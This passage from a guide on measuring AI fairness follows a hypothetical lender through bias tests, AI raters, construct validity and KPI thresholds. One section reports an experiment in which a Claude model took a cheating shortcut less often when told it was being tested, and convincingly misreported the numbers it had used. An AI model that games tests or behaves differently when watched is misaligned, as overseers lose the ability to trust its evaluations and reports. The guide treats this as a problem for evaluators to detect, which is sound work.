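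A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the responses from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. It checked whether a response dismissed the user's view, amplified it, presented political opinions as the model's own, covered only one side, or refused without a good reason. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged prompts, especially liberal ones, produced more bias than neutral or mildly slanted prompts, which produced little.

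That last result is hard to interpret because the prompts are not strictly matched. On border security, the charged liberal question is why the United States funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The charged conservative question is why it doesn't use the military to stop an invasion. The questions differ in content as well as political position, and either difference could affect the score.

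OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes and computer code, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If only one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones. A lender reporting how often its assistant gives biased advice should count only the conversations in which the assistant gave advice.

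Anthropic has reported on political bias for each of its models since February 2025, using pairs of prompts on the same topic from opposing sides. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), its even-handedness score takes into account how well a model engages with opposing perspectives, and the test also measures how often the model refuses to answer. The company acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Its test and OpenAI's use different definitions, so a model could do well on one and worse on the other.

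The lender can match prompts more closely. It writes 200 questions about refusals, each in two versions that are identical except for a detail revealing the applicant's group. It then records whether the assistant mentions the right to have a wrong entry corrected:

| | Group B version: mentioned | Group B version: not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Group A version: mentioned | 150 | 22 |
| Group A version: not mentioned | 8 | 20 |

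The assistant mentioned the right in 86% of replies to group A and 79% of replies to group B. Some mismatches would occur even if the lender sent the same prompt twice, because replies vary. But if the group made no difference, each of the 30 mismatches would be equally likely to favor either group. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur in only about 1.6% of such tests, so the lender should look for a cause.

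Close matching can also hide unequal treatment, because real applicants in the two groups may not write alike. If many people in group B write in a second language, the lender should add pairs that differ only in fluency. Otherwise it could find no gap between the groups even though the assistant gives worse advice to people who make grammatical mistakes.

### Values in real conversations

Testers can only find problems in the situations they think of. The alternative is to study which values a model expresses when people use it. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this for hundreds of thousands of conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. They counted a value when a response stated or demonstrated it. They identified 3,307 values without starting from a fixed list, and organised them into a taxonomy.

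The values varied with the context. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of a parent who asks how to look after a new baby. The reply might emphasise caution and safety, or convenience and practicality. Neither is wrong in itself, so counting how often each value appears can't show whether the model behaved well unless someone has decided which values suit which situation.

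Sharma and colleagues instead began their study of Claude conversations with specific signs of lost autonomy, which makes it easier to say what counts as a bad result. To avoid missing problems that aren't on its list, the lender could first read 200 conversations without a list, then count problems in a larger sample.

Conversation data have two further weaknesses. A reply can express a value without respecting it, as when the assistant tells an applicant that fairness matters and then gives her the wrong deadline for an appeal. Users also differ between contexts, so the assistant may mention caution more often to group B because people in that group ask about riskier loans, not because it treats them differently. Matched prompts can separate these explanations, so the lender can use conversations to find a possible problem and matched prompts to test it.

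### AI models as raters

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so researchers usually have another AI model rate them. The lender should check this model the same way it checked its two reviewers of refusal letters, by comparing the model's ratings with those of people who rated the same replies independently.

Overall agreement can be misleading when lapses are rare. Suppose people judge that 30 of 1,000 replies are bad. A rater that approved every reply would agree with them 97% of the time while catching none of the bad ones. A rater that caught 27 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 20 good replies would agree only slightly more often, 97.7% of the time. The lender should instead report the share of bad replies that the rater catches (90%) and the share of its flags that are correct (57%). A random sample of 300 replies would contain only about nine bad ones, so the lender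 should add some deliberately bad replies written by staff.

Researchers often check one AI rater with another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade answers to easy questions, then used Claude Fable 5.2 to re-examine the answers marked wrong. Claude flagged only 3% of these as possibly correct, which suggests that few of the rejections were mistaken. The audit didn't cover the answers Gemini accepted, so it could not reveal wrong answers that had been marked correct.

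Two AI judges also sorted the wrong answers by cause and agreed on 84% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. This kappa is much higher than the 0.52 for the lender's two reviewers, but two models can make the same mistake, and people only spot-checked the labels.

Disagreement between AI raters can reveal that they interpret a value differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes how the company regraded 250 prompts from its political test with OpenAI's GPT-5. The results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. Staff found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed although one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders were using different ideas of even-handedness, and the company could not have learned this from either grader's scores alone.

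The best-known bias is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that models rate their own writing above that of other models, but that part of the effect may reflect real differences in quality. Quality can't explain the result in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which reports that when the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

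When the lender compares its assistant's explanations of refusals with its staff's, a rater built on the same model as the assistant might favour the assistant's replies even when the staff's are better. The lender should use a model from another developer as the rater, hide who wrote each reply, and have people judge a sample. It should also show each pair in both orders, in case the rater favours whichever reply comes first.

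AI models that run whole evaluations can also mistake a fault in the test setup for a real result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra treated this as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone should read a few of the failed replies before the lender accepts a rise in lapses as real.

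### Why averages hide lapses

Even if an assistant behaves as intended in 97% of its replies, roughly one in four applicants who ask ten questions will get at least one bad reply, assuming lapses are independent. The chance of ten good replies in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%.

Lapses may also be concentrated in one kind of question. Suppose 3% of questions are about a joint loan after a divorce, and the assistant goes wrong on all of these and no others. Its average score is still 97%, but every lapse affects a divorced applicant. The lender can fix this more easily than scattered errors, but only if it scores each kind of question separately.

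Kelly and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers put each question to each model six times, and used the results to calculate how often the model would get all four variants right on four tries each, 16 answers in total:

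| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The benchmark's top five models, listed first in the table, got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by about 7 points on a single try but by 29 points when every answer has to be right.

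If every answer were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families. The leaders did better than that because their failures were clustered. They failed some questions on every try and never failed most questions. Across all 18 models in the study, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants, so a tester who tries a single wording can easily miss one that the model fails.

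The benchmark tests easy questions, not values, and includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so its percentages don't measure how often an assistant will treat an applicant unfairly. But the lender can borrow the design. It could write 50 situations, each in four wordings, and try each wording four times, producing 800 replies. It would then report the share of good replies, the share of situations in which all 16 replies were good, and a list of the situations with at least one bad reply.

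The lender has to decide beforehand whether a refusal to answer counts as a lapse. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because their questions were harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of tries, but this lowered its score on the stricter measure by 4.4 points. Refusing to explain how to correct a wrong entry would be a lapse, but refusing to reveal another customer's debts would be right.

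The lender should also test the assistant with the settings applicants will get. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the stricter measure rose from 35.3% to 67.6% when it reasoned more before each answer. If the lender tested its assistant at the higher reasoning setting and then launched it at the lower one to save money, the test results could greatly overstate how well the assistant performs for applicants.

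### Whether good behaviour under test shows embedded values

Even if the assistant passes every test, the lender may not be able to claim that its values are embedded, meaning that the assistant respects them because of how it was designed. The assistant might behave well only when a prompt looks like a test.

Some early evidence suggests that a model can behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a LessWrong user called peralice put two Claude models in a test environment with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the older Claude Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53%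 with it. The main comparison used a single environment, and peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative.

The same experiments show why testers should compare what a model says with what it does. Fable 5.2 claimed to use numbers that differed from those in its code, but its account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first thought the graders had wrongly flagged it for cheating.

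A sceptic can argue from such results that tests measure only how a model behaves when tested. Training rewards responses that people approve of, and Song and colleagues' work suggests that models can recognise which value a question is about. A model might therefore have learned what a good answer looks like without being disposed to act that way when nobody is checking. On this view, more tests of the same kind add little evidence, even if the model does well on them.

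The opposing view is that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of values, in people as well as machines. We judge a loan officer to be fair by seeing her treat applicants fairly in many different situations. People's questionnaire answers also match their choices poorly, yet few would conclude that people have no values. The drop in Fable 5.2's cheating also has a more innocent possible explanation, since the added line may have made it clearer that the shortcut was unwelcome.

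The disagreement is partly about what the lender needs to know. If it only wants applicants to get fair advice, it needs the assistant to behave well consistently in realistic conditions, for whatever reason. The cause matters a great deal if the lender wants to predict how the assistant will behave in situations nobody has tested. A bad result is also more informative than a good one, because one clear case of the assistant inventing a reason for a refusal proves that it can happen, while 300 replies without a lapse are still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

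The lender can make good results more convincing by making its tests harder for the model to recognise. It can base prompts on real applicants' questions, with personal details removed, and check whether lapses are as rare in live conversations as in the test. It can also run some prompts with and without a line saying they are a test. If the results differ greatly, the ordinary test results may be too favourable.

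The lender can also run the tests with and without its instructions about fairness and transparency, as it can with its own measures for the loan model. If the assistant does equally well without the instructions, its good behaviour probably comes from the developer's training, and the lender could lose that behaviour when the developer replaces the model.

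## Testing whether a metric measures the value

The lender's candidate metrics include the impact ratio, the share of refused applicants who can name the main reason for their refusal, and complaints split by group. Any of these may have little to do with fairness or transparency. Before making one a KPI, the lender should check that repeating the measurement gives much the same result (reliability) and that the result reflects the intended value (construct validity).

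Psychologists developed these checks for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies them to computer systems and argues that many harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between what the developers meant to measure and what they measured.

### Defining the concept first

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels. The first is the *background concept*, which is everything people might mean by a word such as "fairness". The second is the *systematised concept*, an explicit definition that states which observable things count. The third is the *measurement instruments*, such as scoring rules and instructions for raters, and the fourth is the measurements themselves. The lender's criteria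 and indicators correspond roughly to the second level, and its metrics to the third.

In the main example, a team wants to measure how often a language model's output demeans social groups. The team first chooses the groups and lists patterns to look for, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and then writes instructions for raters. A member of one of the groups can read the list and object that it omits slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". She would find it much harder to raise that objection about finished software.

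According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often measure a concept without first defining it precisely. Two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only in general terms. The online workers who contributed to them therefore had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, and may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation counts as one.

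A written definition also helps show what kind of disagreement people are having. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the two sides disagreed about what fairness means, although the dispute appeared to be about formulas.

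### Whether the result repeats

*Test-retest reliability* is the extent to which a measure gives the same result at different times when what it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

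A simple check can sometimes find the fault before launch. The UK's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived in a one-month window, which began when the person applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so get less benefit. Running the calculation for the same person with several different start dates would have exposed the problem.

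The lender can repeat its test of applicants' understanding with a second random sample of 200 from the same month. Two samples of that size can easily differ by up to about ten percentage points by chance. If the first result is 42%, a second result of 37% is no reason to worry, but 60% would suggest that something in the procedure had changed.

Repeating a measurement reduces only random error. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would give a very stable figure that was still too high, especially for men.

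### Whether it measures the right thing

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. The last column applies them to the share of refused applicants who can name the main reason:

| Part | Question | What the lender could check |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Whether vague letters score worse than specific ones |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | What it omits, such as whether applicants can correct a mistake |
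| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | Whether long interviews with some of the same applicants lead to similar verdicts |
| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Whether the score mostly reflects applicants' schooling |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict things that ought to be related? | Whether applicants who can name the reason deal with it before they reapply |
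| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already know about the concept? | Whether explanations in an applicant's first language score higher |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Whether staff start to leave useful details out of letters |

Content validity covers how a measure combines its parts, which is where averaging the A to G grades failed. It also covers what the measure counts. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so its measure includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest.

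Convergent validity is easy to misjudge because two measures with the same flaw will agree. COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that rely on arrests. Two surveys that ask applicants whether they feel informed may also match closely, even if many applicants have misunderstood their letters. The lender should compare its metric with one that has different weaknesses.

AI benchmarks illustrate a problem with discriminant validity. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from a public leaderboard to find the abilities behind them. A standard method from psychology produced one dominant factor, which appeared to be a proxy for model size, so anyone who read it as general ability would largely have been measuring size. Kearns developed a method that accounts for size separately, and it fitted the data better.

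If applicants with degrees score 70% on the lender's test and everyone else scores 25%, the metric partly measures education. The lender therefore can't attribute a higher score to a new letter if the second sample happened to contain more graduates. The low score among applicants without degrees is still a problem, because the letters have to work for everyone.

The seventh part, consequential validity, can rule out a measure that does well on the others. Many US school districts used the teacher ratings to decide who kept their jobs, often with no way to appeal. One study found that the ratings were consistently lower at schools with more poor or non-white pupils. Jacobs and Wallach hold that people should not use a measure in a context where using it would compromise values they want to uphold.

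Validity is a matter of degree, so no metric passes all seven checks completely. Validity also depends on the setting, as with the respect scale from medical AI. Wallach and colleagues admit that nobody can say exactly how much validity is enough, but they expect stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

### How well AI benchmarks do

Many published measures come with little such evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. (Their title, *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, is easy to confuse with that of Rismani and colleagues' review of ethical measures.) A team of 29 experts found that:

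- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested;
- 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity;
- 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar;
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Only about four in ten of the papers had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. Definitions were often contested for alignment benchmarks, which cover concepts such as "harmlessness". In most of the papers, a reader can't tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

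The choice of questions can also undermine a benchmark. Some researchers reuse problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that people can work with on paper, so a model's score may not predict how well it does with larger ones. The lender would have a similar problem if it tested only letters with a single, simple reason for refusal.

The review's percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was an average kappa of 0.52, about the same as between the lender's two reviewers of refusal letters.

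### When cost stood in for need

A well-known case of an invalid proxy comes from US healthcare. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and they use algorithms to find the patients who need it most. These algorithms assess about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

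No database records a patient's need for care as a single number. The manufacturer therefore trained its algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. The algorithm didn't use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors were asked to consider those above the 55th.

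The data included scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Checking the scores against costs would have revealed little wrong, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995.

The researchers found the flaw by comparing the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses is also a proxy, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. But test results also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

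Costs depend on the care people receive as well as the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. Likely reasons include difficulty reaching a clinic or getting time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of costs therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

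Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on the programme by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows the patients with the top 3% of scores:

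| What the algorithm predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs made the algorithm somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have found all three targets reasonable.

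The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The input data and training process stayed the same, so the test shows that most of the bias came from the choice of proxy. It used existing records, so it didn't measure whether anyone received better care.

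*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses this case to illustrate label bias and tells assessors to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for what patients need.

### The same flaw in the lender's complaints

The lender could make a similar mistake with complaints. Its review of existing KPIs concluded that complaints would track fairness if it split them by group. Suppose it does this for complaints about wrong data, and staff then check every refused applicant's file against the original documents:

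| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants | 2,400 | 2,200 |
| Complaints about wrong data | 72 (3%) | 44 (2%) |
| Files with a wrong entry | 240 (10%) | 330 (15%) |
| Complaints as a share of files with a wrong entry | 30% | 13% |

Wrong data is a bigger problem for group B than for group A, but it looks like the reverse in the complaints because members of group B are less likely to complain about it. They may not have spotted the mistake, or they may doubt that the lender will listen.

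The lender can find this out only by comparing the groups on the thing that matters, as the researchers did, and not just on the metric. Checking every file would be expensive, but checking a random sample of a few hundred from each group once a year would probably reveal a gap this large.

### Five questions about the formula

A metric can also mislead because of its arithmetic. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues summarise their work on recommender systems, which suggest things like products, jobs or scientific papers. Researchers have used more than 30 metrics for the fairness of these systems, and the team found mathematical flaws in several. They propose five questions for any new metric:

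1. **Which inputs make the calculation invalid?** Some of the metrics fail because they divide by zero. The impact ratio does this too if the lender approves nobody in either group, which could happen in a quiet week. The lender should report "no result" in that case, because a 0 or a 1 would be misleading.
2. **What is the range?** Suppose an unfairness score runs from 0 (fairest) to 1 in theory, but no possible input gives a result below 0.3 or above 0.6. A score of 0.5 then looks middling, but (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.67, so it is two thirds of the way to the worst case. The team corrected such metrics by rescaling them so that the fairest possible case scores 0 and the least fair scores 1.
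3. **What produces the lowest and highest scores?** For some metrics, nobody knew. The impact ratio is at its best, 1, when the lender approves 60% of each group, but also when it approves 1% of each.
4. **How sensitive is the metric to changes in the input?** Some metrics stayed close to 0 however unfair the recommendations were. If the lender squared the difference between its approval rates, the present gap of 15 percentage points would give a score of 0.0225. A gap twice as large would give 0.09, which still looks reassuringly small on a scale from 0 to 1.
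5. **Does it lead to the same conclusion as an existing metric?** The lender could report both the impact ratio and the difference between approval rates, but they use the same two numbers. As separate KPIs, they would make one finding look like two.

The fifth question can also show that two metrics are both needed. Rampisela and colleagues found that measures of fairness between groups could not replace measures of fairness between individuals.

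The questions are described as a bare minimum, and the healthcare case shows why. Medical cost in dollars is a consistent measure that changes whenever spending does, but it was still the wrong thing to predict.

### Van de Poel's pitfalls

*RRI measurement and assessment* (van de Poel, 2021), a chapter in *Assessment of Responsible Innovation* (Yaghmaei and van de Poel, 2021), describes further problems. It compares eight methods of assessing responsible innovation and divides the pitfalls into problems of measurement and effects on behaviour.

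The basic problem in measuring responsible innovation is that people don't agree on what it is. Van de Poel calls it a *Ballung concept*, from the German for congestion, because it combines many features but has no core that every case shares. The eight methods divided it into such different parts that most of their results can't be compared. A narrower definition would be easier to measure, but some people who now cooperate under the broad term might not accept it.

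He also sees a tension between reliability and validity. A company could be asked whether it has procedures for the relevant ethical issues, but as with the Co-Change labs, the answer can get worse simply because a team has become more aware of them. Counting ethics meetings would give steadier results, but it is a much weaker indicator of how responsible the company is.

The choice of method also affects behaviour. A company that sets its own standards and assesses itself may be tempted to pretend that it meets them, which is known as *window dressing*. Six of the eight methods rely on self-assessment. Outside assessors and hard numbers reduce the risk of window dressing, but they increase the risk of *crowding out*, in which people who used to act from conviction start to act for the reward. If the reward then seems too small, they may do less than before.

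Van de Poel recommends choosing one of three purposes for each assessment method. The examples in the last column are for the lender:

| Purpose | Who should assess | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | The team itself, if it wishes | Judgements that suit the particular case | Letter writers discuss why applicants misunderstood them |
| Accountability | Someone independent | Indicators that outsiders can check and compare | An outside firm repeats the test of understanding every year |
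| Incentives | Preferably someone independent | Indicators that are hard to dispute | Managers' pay depends partly on how many wrong entries they correct |

The purposes conflict because people learn best when they can admit failure, and they are less likely to admit it if an outsider is judging them or their pay is at stake. A small lender may struggle to pay for three separate studies, but it can use the same 200 applicants' answers for the first two purposes if an outside firm collects them and the letter writers can discuss individual answers without fear of punishment.

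### Values that resist measurement

A more basic objection is that some values can't be measured at all. Van de Poel draws on the philosopher G. E. Moore's argument that no factual description can fully define a word like "good", because it always makes sense to ask whether something that fits the description is good. Similarly, even if the lender's letters are accurate, prompt and polite, and nobody complains, it still makes sense to ask whether the lender treats applicants with respect.

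Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about fairness. Some understandings of fairness depend on ideas of justice that comparing two groups' figures leaves out. A lender could equalise approval rates between groups and still owe something to people it treated unfairly in the past.

The usual reply is that an imperfect measure with stated limits is better than none, and the healthcare case gives some evidence for this. Doctors had the final say on many patients, but their judgement did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Only a count of chronic conditions, also an imperfect measure, showed how many sick people the programme was missing.

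Cost was an imperfect measure, and using it did harm. The case for using an imperfect measure therefore depends on stating its limits and on someone acting on them. Such a measure can be worse than none if its errors fall mainly on one group and decisions follow from it automatically.

Moore's argument doesn't rule out measurement either. Van de Poel concludes from it that at least some items in an assessment must require a moral judgement.

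It may be easier to agree on what violates a value like respect than on what satisfies it. For contested concepts, Bean and colleagues similarly suggest stating what does *not* count. The lender could count letters that get the applicant's name wrong, blame her for the lender's own mistake or ignore a question she asked. It should report these counts as signs of disrespect, not as a respect score, because a letter with none of these faults can still be cold and dismissive.

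### A one-page test for a proposed KPI

The lender can fit the main checks on one page. It doesn't need a perfect answer to every question, but it should not adopt a KPI that ranks the groups in the wrong order or would direct help away from those who need it most. The last column shows the answers for complaints about wrong data per 1,000 refusals, which a manager has proposed for comparing groups A and B.

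| Question | How to check | Answer for this KPI |
|---|---|---|
| What should it measure? | Write a definition and show it to applicants from both groups | How often wrong data affects refused applicants |
| What is it for? | Choose learning, accountability or incentives | Accountability |
| What does it miss or wrongly include? | List both, with help from the people affected | It misses everyone who doesn't complain |
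| Does the result repeat? | Measure twice under the same conditions | Yes, two clerks sort the complaints in the same way |
| Does it agree with a different kind of measure? | Choose one with different weaknesses | No, complaints are higher in group A but wrong entries are more common in group B |
| Could it be measuring something else? | Compare people who are alike in the respect that matters | Yes, willingness to complain |
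| Does it predict what it should? | Name an outcome in advance and follow it up | Not yet tested |
| Does the formula behave sensibly? | Try zeros, small groups and the best and worst cases | Partly, since a score of 0 could also mean that the complaints page is broken |
| Does it add anything to existing KPIs? | See whether it ever leads to a different conclusion | Yes, no other KPI covers wrong data |
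| Who suffers if it is wrong? | Ask what the lender would do after a good or bad result | Group B, because the lender would correct group A's data first |
| **Decision** | Adopt, adopt with stated limits, or reject | Reject for comparing the groups, and check a random sample of files from each group instead; keep the complaints as a warning of new problems |

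## Setting thresholds and keeping metrics honest in use

The lender knows that 42% of refused applicants can name the main reason for their refusal. That figure won't change anything until management decides what share is good enough, who has to achieve it and what happens if they miss it.

### From a metric to a KPI

The Tech KPI Working Group sets out three steps for building a KPI. The company picks a very important part of its programme, states the goal of that part, and then works out the steps towards the goal and what would count as success at each one. The goal is the KPI, and most of the numbers come in at the third step. This order makes it harder for the company to invent a goal to fit a figure it already has.

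The Group also warns that critics can use a company's own measurements against it if it finds weaknesses and leaves them alone. The lender should therefore add an owner, a review date and an action to the three steps:

| Part of the KPI | Entry for the refusal letters |
|---|---|
| Goal | Refused applicants understand the main reason for their refusal |
| Steps | Put the main reason first in every letter; compare a sample of letters with the model's actual reasons; test 200 refused applicants |
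| Success | At least 95% of sampled letters give the model's main reason, and at least 70% of the applicants can name it |
| Owner | The head of customer communications; the audit team does the measuring |
| Review date | Every six months, and after any change to the model |
| Action if it fails | Rewrite the letters that applicants most often misunderstood and test again within three months; if that fails too, the matter goes to the board |

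The two conditions for success should not carry equal weight. The Working Group lets a company count a KPI as partly met when it misses some conditions, but a company can also decide that failing one particular condition means failing the whole KPI. Accuracy should be such a condition here, because if the letters give the wrong reason, the applicants who understand them best are the most misled.

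The Group advises companies to use only a few KPIs, perhaps one for each main part of the programme, and says that some of the best programmes choose a single theme each year. A small number is also better because a manager with 25 KPIs can nearly always find a few that have improved. The lender has four criteria for fairness and transparency, so four KPIs are enough: wrongful refusals by group, the impact ratio, understanding of the letters, and corrections. Analysts can keep tracking overrides and complaints as ordinary metrics.

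### Where a threshold comes from

A company will be asked why it set a pass mark at, say, 70%. The Working Group's sample KPIs show how loosely people can set such figures. In them, "materially all" means at least 90% for discrimination by AI and more than 95% for government demands for data that need a senior decision. But a company that sells products able to collect biometric data needs a monitoring plan for only 75% of its government contracts. The Group explains that governments often refuse to change contract terms, so the lower figure seems to reflect what companies can get their customers to accept rather than how much harm is at stake. That may be realistic, but a company that sets a threshold this way should say so.

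The lender can draw on four sources for its thresholds, and each has a weakness.

The four-fifths rule supplies the 0.8 threshold for the impact ratio, but its federal source is being phased out. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the question behind US civil rights law still applies to any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law. The lender can likewise ask whether each input to its model predicts repayment. If it adopts 0.8 only because an agency once did, it will have no reason to keep the threshold when the agency drops it.

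The lender can use its own results at launch, 0.75 and 42%, as a **baseline** and treat any fall as a warning. This helps the lender notice change, but it also makes whatever was true at launch look normal, including the 58% of applicants who couldn't name the reason.

Comparison with **the previous process** is useful when the choice is between the model and the loan officers, provided that both faced similar applicants. If the loan officers' old letters scored 30% on the same test, the new ones are an improvement, but that alone doesn't make them acceptable.

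The lender can seek agreement on each threshold with the applicants who helped write the criteria, by showing them what it would mean in practice. At 70%, three in ten refused applicants still won't know why they were refused. The applicants may ask for 90%, and management may answer that this would need a phone call to every applicant. Neither side can calculate the right answer, but the lender can publish the figure they settle on, the objections and the cost that decided it.

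The first three sources give a number with little effort. I would not rely on any of them alone for a KPI about how people are treated, because none involves asking those people.

### Targets and red lines

A lender that reaches 68% against a target of 70% has nearly succeeded, but a *red line* is a boundary that the system must never cross. The World Economic Forum gives the example of an AI system making harmful decisions without human oversight. It wants organisations to agree on red lines with a range of stakeholders, test for breaches before launch and monitor for them in real time so that a person can step in at once.

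Nobody may offset a breach of a red line with good results elsewhere. Under the Working Group's KPI on child trafficking, a company can fail because of a single overt case on its platform, however good its procedures are. The Group limits this rule to *overt* cases because it thinks no company could prevent every hidden one. That limit is sensible, since staff will soon ignore a red line they cross every week through no fault of their own.

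The lender's red lines might be that its chat assistant never reveals one customer's debts to another, and that nobody changes a decision because of an applicant's group. A 15-point gap in approval rates would make a poor red line, because management has to weigh its causes. Finding no breaches in a sample can't prove that they never happen, so besides tests the lender needs technical barriers, such as giving the assistant access to only one customer's file at a time.

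### How much a ratio of 0.75 can prove

An impact ratio from a sample is partly luck, and a *95% confidence interval* shows how much. If the lender repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true ratio. The calculation has four steps:

1. An approval rate p from n applicants has a variance of p(1 − p)/n.
2. A ratio depends on proportional errors, so divide by p². This gives (1 − p)/(np), where np is simply the number of people approved. It is approximately the variance of the logarithm of the rate.
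3. The groups are separate samples, so add their variances and take the square root to get the standard error.
4. Multiply the standard error by 1.96 and raise e to that power. Divide the ratio by the result for the lower limit, and multiply for the upper limit.

In the test, the lender approved 3,600 of 6,000 applicants in group A (60%) and 1,800 of 4,000 in group B (45%):

standard error = √(0.40/3,600 + 0.55/1,800) = 0.0204

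e^(1.96 × 0.0204) = 1.041

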